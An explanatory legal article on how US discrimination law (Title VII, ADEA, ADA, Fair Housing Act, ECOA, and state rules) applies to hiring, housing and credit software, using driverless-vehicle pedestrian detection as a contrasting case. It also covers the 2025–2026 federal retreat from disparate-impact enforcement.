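# Legal exposure for discriminatory AI systems, with autonomous vehicles as a case

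## How discrimination law applies to a decision made by software

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, lenders and certain other bodies from treating people worse because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. People who share one of these traits form a *protected group*. Congress wrote the main American statutes from the 1960s onward, when people made these decisions themselves. Employers now use software to screen job applicants, landlords use it to score tenants, and lenders use it to price loans. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment, has no exception for decisions made by software. But software changes the evidence, because the people involved may not know why the program rejected someone. It also often adds a possible defendant, because the firm that wrote the program is seldom the firm that uses it.

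In one hypothetical case, a woman applies for a supervisor's job at a logistics company. The company uses a screening program, bought from a software firm, that scores every application and passes the top fifth to a recruiter. Her score is too low, and she receives a rejection the same evening without anyone having read her application. Nobody at either firm intends to turn women away, but over the year the program passes on a smaller share of the women who apply than of the men.

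In the other case, a nine-year-old girl crosses a road at dusk in front of a driverless taxi. The vehicle's software detects her half a second later than it would have detected an adult in the same spot. At 40 kilometres an hour, the taxi travels about five and a half metres in that time, and it hits her. She is a *bystander*, meaning that she has had no dealings with the firm that makes or runs the vehicle.

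### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The rejected applicant could sue under either of two theories. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and it requires proof of intent. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces, bars an employer from refusing to hire a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The trait need not be the only reason, and an applicant wins if she shows that it was "a motivating factor". This claim is simple when somebody has told the program to mark women down, but our applicant has no reason to think that anybody did.

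*Disparate impact* means unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral practice, with no need to prove intent. The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). At Duke Power's generating station in Draper, North Carolina, 14 of the 95 employees were Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in any other department. It then dropped that policy but required a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests for any job outside Labor. Existing workers without a diploma could later qualify for transfer by passing a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test.

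The company applied these rules to white and Black workers alike, but the effects on the two groups differed greatly. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate in the diploma and test rules, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to school. The Supreme Court accepted these points but still ruled against the company, holding that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

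The Court decided the case on business need. Duke Power had adopted the requirements without studying whether they predicted good work, believing they would generally raise the quality of its staff. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotions. The Court required the employer to show that a requirement bears a manifest relationship to the job, and Duke Power could not. Employers may still test applicants and prefer the better qualified.

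Eighteen years later the Court made such claims harder to win. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) it left the burden of persuasion on business need with the employee. The U.S. Congress, in the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, found that the decision had weakened civil rights protection and wrote the doctrine into Title VII. A claim now has three steps, which the U.S. Code sets out in *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*:

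1. The person complaining demonstrates that the employer uses a particular employment practice and that this practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". This is the defence of *business necessity*.
3. An employer that succeeds at this can still lose if the person complaining demonstrates a *less discriminatory alternative* and the employer refuses to adopt it. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights describes this as a practice that has less adverse impact and meets the employer's needs equally well.

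The statute defines "demonstrates" to mean that the party with the burden must both produce evidence and persuade the court, so an employer cannot get past the second step merely by naming a plausible reason. Explaining how large a disparity must be, and what counts as good evidence of necessity, requires a worked example with figures.

Our applicant must identify the practice she is challenging, but she need not show that anyone wanted fewer women. Identifying the practice is harder with software. Duke Power's diploma rule had one input and one threshold, and everybody at the plant knew it, whereas a program may combine hundreds of inputs into a single score. Under a provision Congress passed in 1991, if she can show that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Housing and credit law have their own disparate-impact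 rules. The doctrine as a whole is under attack, and critics such as Morenoff (2026) question whether the text of Title VII supports it at all.

Business necessity is not a defence to disparate treatment. An employer that deliberately scores women lower cannot defend the practice by proving that it is profitable. This is one reason it matters whether anyone can find intent in a trained program.

### How a program comes to treat groups unequally

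Developers typically build modern screening programs by training them on past examples rather than writing the rules by hand. They label each example, for instance as "hired" or "not hired", and a training algorithm adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the program's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Any pattern in the examples can end up in the weights, including patterns no one noticed.

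One source of bias is skewed data, in which a group appears too seldom. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, labelled the people in four public collections of street photographs by age, and counted 19,524 adults and 591 children. They used the images for testing, but if a training set had the same mix, an algorithm that minimises the average error over everyone would reduce that average as much by cutting the error on adults by one percentage point as by cutting the error on children by thirty-three. Training would therefore give little weight to errors on children unless the designers reweighted the examples or collected more images of children.

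Adding more data does not correct bad labels. If a company trains a program on ten years of its recruiters' choices, the labels record whom the recruiters liked, and the program will reproduce their preferences along with their judgment. If a consultant had trained a model on Duke Power's files from the early 1960s to predict which workers belonged in the better-paid departments, every positive example would have been white. A model that matched those labels perfectly would have been accurate by the only measure available, and would have restored the racial exclusion that the company dropped in 1965.

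Removing race and sex from a program's inputs often fails to prevent discrimination because of *proxies*, which are permitted inputs that correlate with a protected trait. Postcode is the standard example. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two districts, and members of a minority make up 80 of the applicants from the first district and 10 from the second. A program that deducts points for living in the first district penalises 80 of the 90 minority applicants (89%) and 20 of the other 110 (18%), even though it has no record of who belongs to the minority. Deleting the postcode may not help much, since a large model can infer the same information from schools, shopping habits or gaps in employment.

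*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that a ban on protected inputs can shelter discrimination, because the owner of a "race-blind" system can say that its output could not have depended on race. The chapter cites Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie, who studied software that advises on criminal sentences. They found race so closely correlated with other factors that withholding it would not prevent unequal recommendations and might make them worse. This is a strong objection, but it does not show that withholding protected inputs is always useless. A program that uses a few inputs, each clearly related to the job, leaves far less room for proxies than one that uses all the data the firm can buy.

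### Why intent is hard to locate, and in whom

When a manager rejects an applicant, her lawyer can question the manager, read the emails and compare the treatment of similar candidates. With a trained model, it is unclear whose intent to examine. The Harvard chapter lists the possibilities: the many people whose past decisions make up the training data, the engineers who chose that data and tested the result, and the customers who use the system in ways the engineers may not have foreseen. Many systems also use components and data from several suppliers, so the people involved can change from one use to the next. The lawyer cannot question the model either, and its weights include no reasons for its decisions. The chapter makes these points about the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments, but an applicant who accuses a private employer of disparate treatment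 faces the same difficulty.

In 2015 Amazon discovered that a résumé-screening algorithm it had built but not put to use was marking down women's résumés. The Harvard chapter argues that if the company had used it, an employee's noticing that it favoured men would not by itself have made an accidental bias intentional under the Constitution. The discovery would have hurt the company in a disparate-impact case, though, because adjusting the algorithm would have been an obvious alternative.

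Claims of intentional discrimination may still be viable when software makes the decision. In June 2022 the federal government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over the system that chose which users saw housing advertisements. The government alleged that Meta intentionally discriminated through the way it designed and used its algorithms, which disproportionately sent advertisements for homes in majority-Black areas to Black users and those for majority-white areas to white users. Meta soon settled, agreeing to add a second system that rebalances who sees each advertisement, and the settlement left open whether such design choices amount to intent. When no such choices come to light, an applicant has to rely on outcomes, which she can count, so disparate impact matters more for decisions made by software than it did for those made by managers.

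Counting them requires records, which are usually split between two organizations. The *developer* is the firm that makes an automated system, and the *deployer* is the firm or public body that uses it on people. For our applicant, the software firm is the developer and the logistics company is the deployer. The developer knows what went into the training data, while the deployer knows who applied and who got through. A Colorado statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027 regulates both developers and deployers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). Title VII instead refers to the employer and "any agent" of the employer, so courts must decide whether a software firm is an *agent*, meaning someone to whom another has delegated a function.

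The division between developer and deployer can be quite different for vehicles. A robotaxi company that builds its own driving software and runs the taxis is both. A privately owned car with a driver-assistance system may have no deployer, only a manufacturer and an owner who is supposed to watch the road.

### How a vehicle detects a pedestrian

The taxi that hit the girl also depended on trained software in its *perception system*, the sensors and programs with which a vehicle finds and classifies what is around it. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, combines several kinds of sensor. Cameras supply colour and enough detail to read a sign or a traffic light. Lidar uses laser beams to build a three-dimensional picture of the scene, by day or night. Radar tracks the distance, speed and size of objects in any light and in bad weather. A program called a detector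 searches the sensor data for objects and marks each pedestrian it finds with a box and a confidence score. Other software predicts where each person or car will be over the next few seconds, a planner picks a path and speed, and a control system turns the plan into steering and braking. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that errors at one stage carry over to the next. For example, a planner cannot allow for a child who is missing from the data it receives.

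Not every vehicle works this way now. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a shift toward "end-to-end" systems, in which a network trained as a whole turns sensor data into driving commands. Tesla's driving software has worked like this since 2024, and its robotaxis rely on cameras alone. The paper reports that such systems had begun to outperform the older chain by 2024–2025. But according to Kapse, engineers struggle to trace a bad decision by such a system to its cause. An injured pedestrian could then have the same problem as the rejected applicant, because no identifiable step produced the harmful output.

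Where a separate detector does exist, researchers can measure how often it fails. The usual figure is the *miss rate*, the share of pedestrians really present that a detector fails to find. Li and colleagues write it as

MR = 1 − TP / (TP + FN),

where TP is the number of pedestrians the detector found and FN the number it missed. If 200 people appear in a set of images and the detector finds 170, the miss rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. To count as found, a person must have a detected box that overlaps sufficiently with the true box, which a human annotator has drawn. The test divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and the result must exceed 50%. Two boxes of 100 units each that share 60 units cover 140 between them, which gives 43%, so that person counts as missed even though the detector had noticed something in roughly the right place.

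The miss rate leaves out false alarms, such as when the detector mistakes a postbox for a person. Developers trade one error against the other when they set the confidence score below which the vehicle ignores a detection, so any miss rate partly reflects a design decision. The miss rate is also measured on single images. A moving vehicle takes many images each second and may also have lidar and radar, so it may detect a child in the next image after missing her in one. For the girl in the road, a higher miss rate would most likely have meant late detection, which is what happened to her. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) warned that such gaps could lead to "disparate impact in the form of biased crash outcomes". The phrase describes the harm well, but a disparate-impact claim under Title VII needs an employment practice, and a vehicle's failure to detect a pedestrian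 is not one.

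## Finding the law that covers a hiring, housing or credit system

The United States has no general statute against discriminatory software. Congress has passed separate laws for different kinds of decisions, so the law that covers a system depends on what its owner uses it for, and hardly at all on how it works. A program that predicts reliability from a person's credit history falls under employment law when a firm uses it to hire, housing law when a landlord uses it to choose tenants, and credit law when a bank uses it to approve loans.

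Which statute applies depends on the decision the program makes or influences, the trait by which outcomes differ, and the relationship between the person affected and the organisation that decides, such as applicant and employer, renter and landlord, or borrower and lender. A delivery app that ranks its couriers makes decisions about work, but Title VII may not apply because it protects employees and applicants for employment, and courts do not count genuine independent contractors as either. A statute may also cover the decision without protecting the trait. Title VII covers hiring but not age, so a man whom a program rejects for being 58 needs a different law.

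Five federal statutes cover most discrimination in hiring, housing and credit. Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) and Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) cover employment. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers lending. The statutes differ in whom they bind and protect, and even more in what a successful claimant receives.

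| Statute | Who must comply | Protected traits | Have courts accepted disparate impact? | Who may sue | What a court can award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employers with 15 or more employees; employment agencies; unions | Race, colour, religion, sex (including pregnancy), national origin | Yes: *Griggs* (1971), then Congress in 1991 | The person harmed, after a charge to the EEOC; the EEOC; the Attorney General | Back pay, orders to hire, legal fees. Compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination only, with a cap |
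| ADEA | Employers with 20 or more employees; employment agencies; unions | Age, from 40 upward | Yes for employees: *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). Courts disagree about job applicants | The person harmed, 60 days after a charge to the EEOC; the EEOC | Back pay, orders to hire, legal fees. Double back pay if the violation was wilful |
| ADA, Title I | Employers with 15 or more employees; employment agencies; unions | Disability | Yes: *Raytheon Co. v. Hernandez* (2003) | As under Title VII | As under Title VII, plus damages for failing to make a reasonable accommodation |
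| Fair Housing Act | Landlords, sellers, agents and mortgage lenders, except some small owners | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, having children in the household | Yes: *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) | Anyone harmed, within two years; the federal government | Actual and punitive damages, injunctions, legal fees |
| ECOA | Creditors, for consumer and business loans | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, good-faith use of consumer credit rights | Lower courts have; the Supreme Court has not ruled | The loan applicant, within five years; the federal government | Actual damages, legal fees, punitive damages up to $10,000 each with a class-action cap |

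### Thresholds and deadlines

Title VII covers an employer that had fifteen or more employees on each working day of at least twenty weeks in the current or previous year. The ADEA uses the same count but requires twenty employees, so a firm of seventeen can be liable under Title VII but not the ADEA. In housing, an owner who lives in a building of up to four homes and rents out the others is largely exempt from the Fair Housing Act. If that owner rejects someone because of race, however, the renter can sue under an 1866 provision, now in the U.S. Code, that gives all citizens the same right to lease property as white citizens. The renter must prove intent, so the provision would not help someone rejected because of an unintended racial pattern in a score.

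Job applicants have the shortest deadlines. Under the Title VII text that the EEOC publishes, the woman the logistics company's program rejected must file a charge with the agency within 180 days, or within 300 if she first goes to a state agency that handles such complaints. That period normally starts with the rejection, and Title VII does not require the company to tell her that software scored her, so much of it may pass before she has reason to suspect a pattern. The EEOC investigates and may sue. If it dismisses the charge, or if 180 days pass without a suit or settlement, it must notify her, and she then has 90 days to sue. A rejected renter or borrower can sue without first filing a charge with an agency.

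Applicants have had to bring most of these cases themselves. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had never filed its own suit over an employer's use of artificial intelligence. Its closest case, filed in 2022, was against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose application software used a fixed rule to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000. The rule was disparate treatment by age, which the ADEA plainly forbids, and it could be identified without statistics.

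### What a successful claimant recovers

A job applicant who proves disparate impact can recover less than one who proves intentional discrimination. The U.S. Code allows applicants compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, and explicitly excludes disparate impact. Compensatory damages cover harms such as emotional distress, and punitive damages punish an employer that acted with malice or reckless indifference to the applicant's rights. The law caps the combined total for each claimant according to the employer's size: $50,000 for up to 100 employees, $100,000 for up to 200, $200,000 for up to 500, and $300,000 for more than 500.

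Suppose the supervisor's job paid $70,000, the woman found other work at $55,000, and a court ruled in her favour two years after the rejection. Back pay replaces the wages she lost, less what she earned elsewhere, so she receives $30,000. The court can also order the company to hire her and to pay her lawyers and expert witnesses. If the company has 600 employees and she proves intent, a jury could award her up to $300,000 more. If she proves only disparate impact, she gets nothing for distress.

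Disparate-impact claims can still be expensive for a large employer. If women lost fifty such jobs in the year because of the program, back pay alone would come to $1.5 million. Exposure grows with the number of jobs lost and how long the program runs.

Under Title VII, an employer can owe back pay for discrimination it did not intend. The back pay provision refers to an employer that has "intentionally engaged" in an unlawful practice, but in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), another case about employment tests, the Supreme Court held that an employer's good faith is not enough to defeat back pay.

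People can also bring race claims under section 1981, a statute older than Title VII. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Kolstad v. American Dental Assn*, some victims of racial discrimination at work could already win damages under section 1981 when Title VII offered only remedies such as back pay and reinstatement, but victims of sex or religious discrimination could not. The 1991 caps on Title VII damages do not apply to section 1981, so a Black applicant who proves intent can recover more than a woman with the same evidence about sex. Section 1981 does not cover disparate impact.

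Remedies differ under the other statutes. Under the ADEA, a claimant who proves either intentional discrimination or disparate impact gets back pay, doubled if the violation was wilful, but nothing for distress. Under the Fair Housing Act, a renter who proves disparate impact can recover her actual losses, including distress, so she may recover more than a job applicant with equally good evidence. Punitive damages generally depend on the landlord's state of mind.

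A lender that violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is liable for actual damages and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 to each individual claimant. In setting punitive damages, the court considers how intentional the violation was, how persistent it was, and the lender's resources. In a class action, punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A small lender worth $20 million would pay at most $200,000 in punitive damages, or $20 each for a class of 10,000. A class therefore has to rely on actual damages, which applicants who were refused a loan often struggle to quantify.

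### Disability, age and credit

Disability claims depend less on statistics. Title I of the ADA forbids selection criteria that screen out a person with a disability, or tend to, unless they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. One applicant can bring this claim without showing how many others with the same disability were rejected. For example, a person with a stammer can challenge a program that scores recorded interviews partly on fluent speech. Disabilities vary so much that comparing group rates might not reveal the problem. The employer must also offer a reasonable accommodation, such as an interview with a person, unless that would cause undue hardship. An employer that fails to do so can owe compensatory and punitive damages within the caps, unless it made a good-faith effort to find an accommodation.

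Older job applicants may not be able to bring disparate-impact claims, because the age discrimination statute is worded differently from Title VII. Title VII forbids an employer to classify "employees or applicants for employment" in ways that harm their opportunities because of a protected trait. The corresponding clause of the *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967* (ADEA), which the EEOC also enforces, mentions only "employees". Federal appeals courts in Atlanta (2016) and Chicago (2019) concluded that applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. In support of that reading, Congress added applicants to the Title VII clause in 1972 but did not add them to the ADEA clause, which suggests the difference was deliberate. The opposing argument is that the Title VII clause also mentioned only employees in 1971, when the Supreme Court applied it to Duke Power's hiring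 requirements in *Griggs*. This argument fits the history better, but both appeals courts rejected it, so an older applicant's prospects depend on where the case is heard.

Even where a disparate-impact claim for age discrimination is available, it is weaker than its Title VII counterpart. An employer can defend a practice by proving that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age. The employer does not have to show business necessity, and it does not lose because a less discriminatory alternative existed.

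Credit is the most contested of the five. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed traits and has no phrase about effects like the one in Title VII. But for almost fifty years Regulation B, which implements ECOA, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test". In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed that language and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments before making the change, most of them opposed. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center, objects that the change contradicts decades of consistent decisions by Congress, courts and regulators. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but courts may still interpret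 the statute independently.

Lenders may have some protection even if the courts reject the CFPB's reading. ECOA excuses anything a lender does in good faith in conformity with an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that relied on the new Regulation B and stopped checking its model for unequal effects would surely raise that defence. It is harder to predict whether the defence would succeed, because the rule removes a ground of liability and does not direct lenders to do anything.

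### State rules on hiring software

A state may add its own rules for the same decisions. Title VII leaves state liability in place unless the state law requires or permits something that Title VII forbids. ECOA also allows state laws that protect borrowers better, although a borrower with claims under both federal and state law must choose one for money damages.

California's rules on automated decision systems in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They interpret an existing statute, the Fair Employment and Housing Act, which applies to employers with five or more employees and protects more traits than federal law, including marital status. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines such a system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision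 making" about an employment benefit. The definition therefore covers a résumé filter even when a recruiter makes the final decision. It also covers puzzle games that measure reaction time, software that analyses faces or voices in online interviews, and programs that choose who sees a job advertisement.

California's rules forbid an employer to use a system that discriminates on a protected ground, subject to any available defence. They expressly cover proxies, so an employer may be liable for a program that deducts points by postcode. A game or questionnaire that draws out information about a disability, perhaps without the employer wanting it, may amount to an unlawful medical inquiry, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025).

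No provision requires employers to test their software for bias, but evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim or a defence. So are the quality and date of the tests, their results and what the employer did about them. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* treats this as pressure on employers to audit, which seems right. A firm that never tested has no test results to offer in its defence, and one that found a disparity and kept using the software anyway may be in a worse position. Employers must also keep the system's data, applications and selection criteria for four years, up from two under the old rule. Our applicant could use those records to count how many women the program passed on.

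The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use artificial intelligence that "has the effect of subjecting employees ..." on a protected ground. The same provision forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. It does not require intent, and it lists no defence of business necessity, so courts will have to decide whether to allow one. It generally applies to anyone with at least one employee in the state for twenty weeks of the year. A design studio with four staff in Chicago must therefore comply, even though it is too small to be covered by Title VII or California's rules.

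The employer must also notify employees that it is using artificial intelligence for these purposes, which federal law does not require. It is unclear whether the provision covers ordinary job applicants, because it protects "employees" and the Illinois Human Rights Act's definition of that word does not mention them. Excluding them would make little sense, however, since the provision's list of covered decisions begins with recruitment and hiring. The Act also covers property, credit and public accommodations, according to Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024), but the provision on artificial intelligence applies only to employment.

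### A résumé screener, a tenant score and a loan model

For the logistics company's screening program, the decision is hiring, the relationship is applicant and employer, and the trait is sex, so Title VII applies, as does state law in California or Illinois. More than one trait may matter, because one program can disadvantage several groups at once. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, illustrates this. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has depression and anxiety. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) sets out the claims that he and three other plaintiffs are pursuing.

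The plaintiffs suing Workday allege disparate impact by race and sex under Title VII, by age under the ADEA, by disability under the ADA, and by race, sex and age under California law. They argue that employment gaps can stand in for disability, years of experience for age, and choice of college for race. The judge let the claims proceed, including the age claim by applicants, because Workday may have acted as its customers' agent. Neither the allegations nor the ruling proves that the software discriminates, but an employer should check a screening program against every trait that the employment statutes protect, since a single rejection can support claims under four of those statutes.

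Suppose a landlord with 300 flats buys a score built from credit records, eviction filings and criminal records, and refuses anyone below 600. The Fair Housing Act applies because a landlord is deciding whether to rent to someone. If Black applicants fall below 600 twice as often as white applicants, they can bring a disparate-impact claim. Families with children may also have a claim if the score marks down large households. A 22-year-old rejected for a short credit history has no age claim under the Act, because it does not cover age discrimination.

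The federal Fair Housing Act does not protect tenants who use housing vouchers, which are public subsidies toward the rent, as a group, but California and Illinois forbid landlords to discriminate by source of income. Even under federal law, a screening score that leaves out the subsidy when estimating whether someone can afford the flat may have a disparate impact by race, if voucher holders in that area are disproportionately Black.

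The law that covers a loan model also depends on what the loan is for. A model that approves car loans falls under ECOA alone, where disparate impact is now in doubt. If the same bank uses it for mortgages, the Fair Housing Act applies as well, and the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact under that statute. A mortgage applicant would therefore do better to plead the housing claim first, though she cannot recover under both statutes for the same loan. The statutes also differ in some of the traits they protect. ECOA covers marital status and income from public assistance, while the Fair Housing Act covers disability and families with children. A statistically sound credit-scoring system may consider an applicant's age but may not count an elderly applicant's age against her. The designers of the bank's model therefore need to know what it has learned about age, even if nobody sues.

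### The relationship that each statute requires

Each of these laws applies only to a transaction in which somebody is seeking or holding a job, a home or a loan. The Fair Housing Act lets the widest range of people bring claims. In *Trafficante v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Co.* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed one Black and one white tenant to sue over their landlord's treatment of non-white people who wanted to rent there, because the tenants had lost the benefits of living in an integrated community. But even that case depended on how a landlord treated people seeking homes.

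The nine-year-old girl hit by the driverless taxi was not seeking anything from the company that runs it. Suppose the taxi's detector misses 10% of adults and 20% of children. An employer whose hiring program had a gap that large between men and women could be sued under Title VII. The detector's gap breaks none of the five statutes, although Title VII does apply to the taxi company when it hires technicians. Laws on transport, public places and federally funded programmes cover other relationships, such as that between passenger and carrier, and the girl was not a passenger.

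## Checking whether a claim about unequal effects can still be brought

A company can still be sued over the unequal effects of its software under most of the statutes that cover hiring, housing and credit, even though the federal government has been giving up disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025. The President largely decides which cases federal agencies pursue, but Congress and the courts decide what a private person may sue for, and each state decides what its own laws forbid. When an agency stops bringing a type of case, the statute and any state laws on the same subject remain unchanged.

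The EEOC's retreat still hurts the woman whom the logistics company's program rejected. She must file a charge with the agency before she can sue, but she can no longer count on it to investigate a statistical pattern. An EEOC lawsuit would also avoid two obstacles she would face if she sued on her own. Under *General Telephone Co. v. EEOC* (1980), the agency can seek relief for a whole group of applicants without asking a court to certify a class. Under *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), an arbitration clause that an applicant signed does not bind the agency. However, she has lost the possibility of such a lawsuit more than an established protection, since the EEOC's best-known lawsuit over hiring software, against iTutorGroup, concerned a deliberate rule on age and not a statistical pattern.

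### The federal retreat, 2025–2026

President Trump began the federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement with Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. It directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Under Title VII, an employer can defend a practice that has unequal effects by proving business necessity, so the order is inaccurate when it says disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. The Justice Department quotes that passage in a later announcement. The order remains the basis for most of what followed, but it is an instruction to agencies and cannot amend a statute.

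On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the parts of its Title VI regulations that covered unequal effects. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The repeal applies to bodies that the Department funds, such as local police forces. Private plaintiffs already could not sue over effects under Title VI. After the repeal, the Department's Title VI rules no longer give anyone a way to challenge a police force's software over unintended racial effects.

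The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has moved more cautiously. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) of 14 January proposed to rescind regulations from 2013 that recognise disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and set out who must prove what. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains that HUD would leave the courts to decide whether and how such claims apply, without calling them invalid. The rescission was still a proposal in late April, when Lehman (2026) described its likely effects in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. A landlord should check whether it has since become final, but a rejected renter can bring a claim either way, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act itself allows disparate impact claims. If the rescission is final,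 both sides would have to argue from court decisions instead of the written test in the regulations.

In its rule on credit, the CFPB went further than HUD and took the position that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. It proposed the change on 13 November 2025 and published the final version on 22 April 2026. Before the rule took effect in July, the CFPB had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intent, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Advocacy groups and private companies have sued to overturn the rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). One of the companies helps lenders find and reduce bias in credit models.

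The EEOC's best-known action did not change its rules on disparate impact. On 29 June 2026 it voted to rescind its 1979 affirmative action guidelines and a related section of its compliance manual (EEOC, 2026). Those guidelines had told employers that if they found unequal effects in their own hiring, they could respond with goals and timetables that took account of race or sex. The disparate impact rules are in a separate document, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which explains how an employer can validate a test, meaning show with evidence that it measures or predicts job performance.

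The EEOC intends to rescind the Uniform Guidelines too. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The agency has since sent the rescission to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports, but it does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. Rescission would not obviously help employers, because they would still have to prove business necessity in court but would have no official method for proving it. The National Law Review article advises them to keep their validation records, since judges may continue to apply the Guidelines' principles.

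Other agencies have followed. At the end of July the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for hiring in the federal civil service, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations, although it still requires job-related tests based on sound job analysis. The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). An employer whose program deducts points for an arrest therefore no longer has the agency's advice on how to do so lawfully, but its liability under Title VII has not changed.

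### The argument of the June 2026 opinion

The most ambitious federal step is a legal opinion of 9 June 2026 by the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the President and federal agencies. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked in February whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency interpreted them. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the provisions are unconstitutional under that interpretation and valid only if courts and agencies read them much more narrowly.

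The argument begins with *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another. The challenger has to show a discriminatory purpose. The Constitution also forbids the government to discriminate by race without an exceptionally strong justification, and the government may not get around that ban by pressing private firms to discriminate.

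The Office then argues that disparate-impact liability creates this pressure, because nearly every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others. An employer liable for effects alone will watch its racial totals and adjust its decisions until the gaps close. Suppose 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants pass a hiring test. The employer could pay for a study to validate the test, but the Office counts up to 34 "essential" items of documentation for such a study under the Uniform Guidelines. A quota might be cheaper, and the employer would then be choosing people by race to avoid a lawsuit that federal law made possible.

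To avoid this result, the Office reads the statute so that unequal effects serve only as evidence of intent. An employer would be liable only for practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". This changes each of the three steps in a Title VII claim:

- The person complaining must show, from the first court filing onward, that the particular practice caused the disparity. Other causes, such as unequal schooling, do not count against the employer.
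- The employer need show only that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school diploma requirements are presumptively job-related.
- A less discriminatory alternative must work just as well, with cost taken into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

On this reading, our rejected applicant would almost certainly lose. She would have to trace the gap to a particular practice before seeing how the program worked. The company could answer that ranking applicants by predicted success is a sensible way to fill a job, and it would not have to prove that the predictions were accurate.

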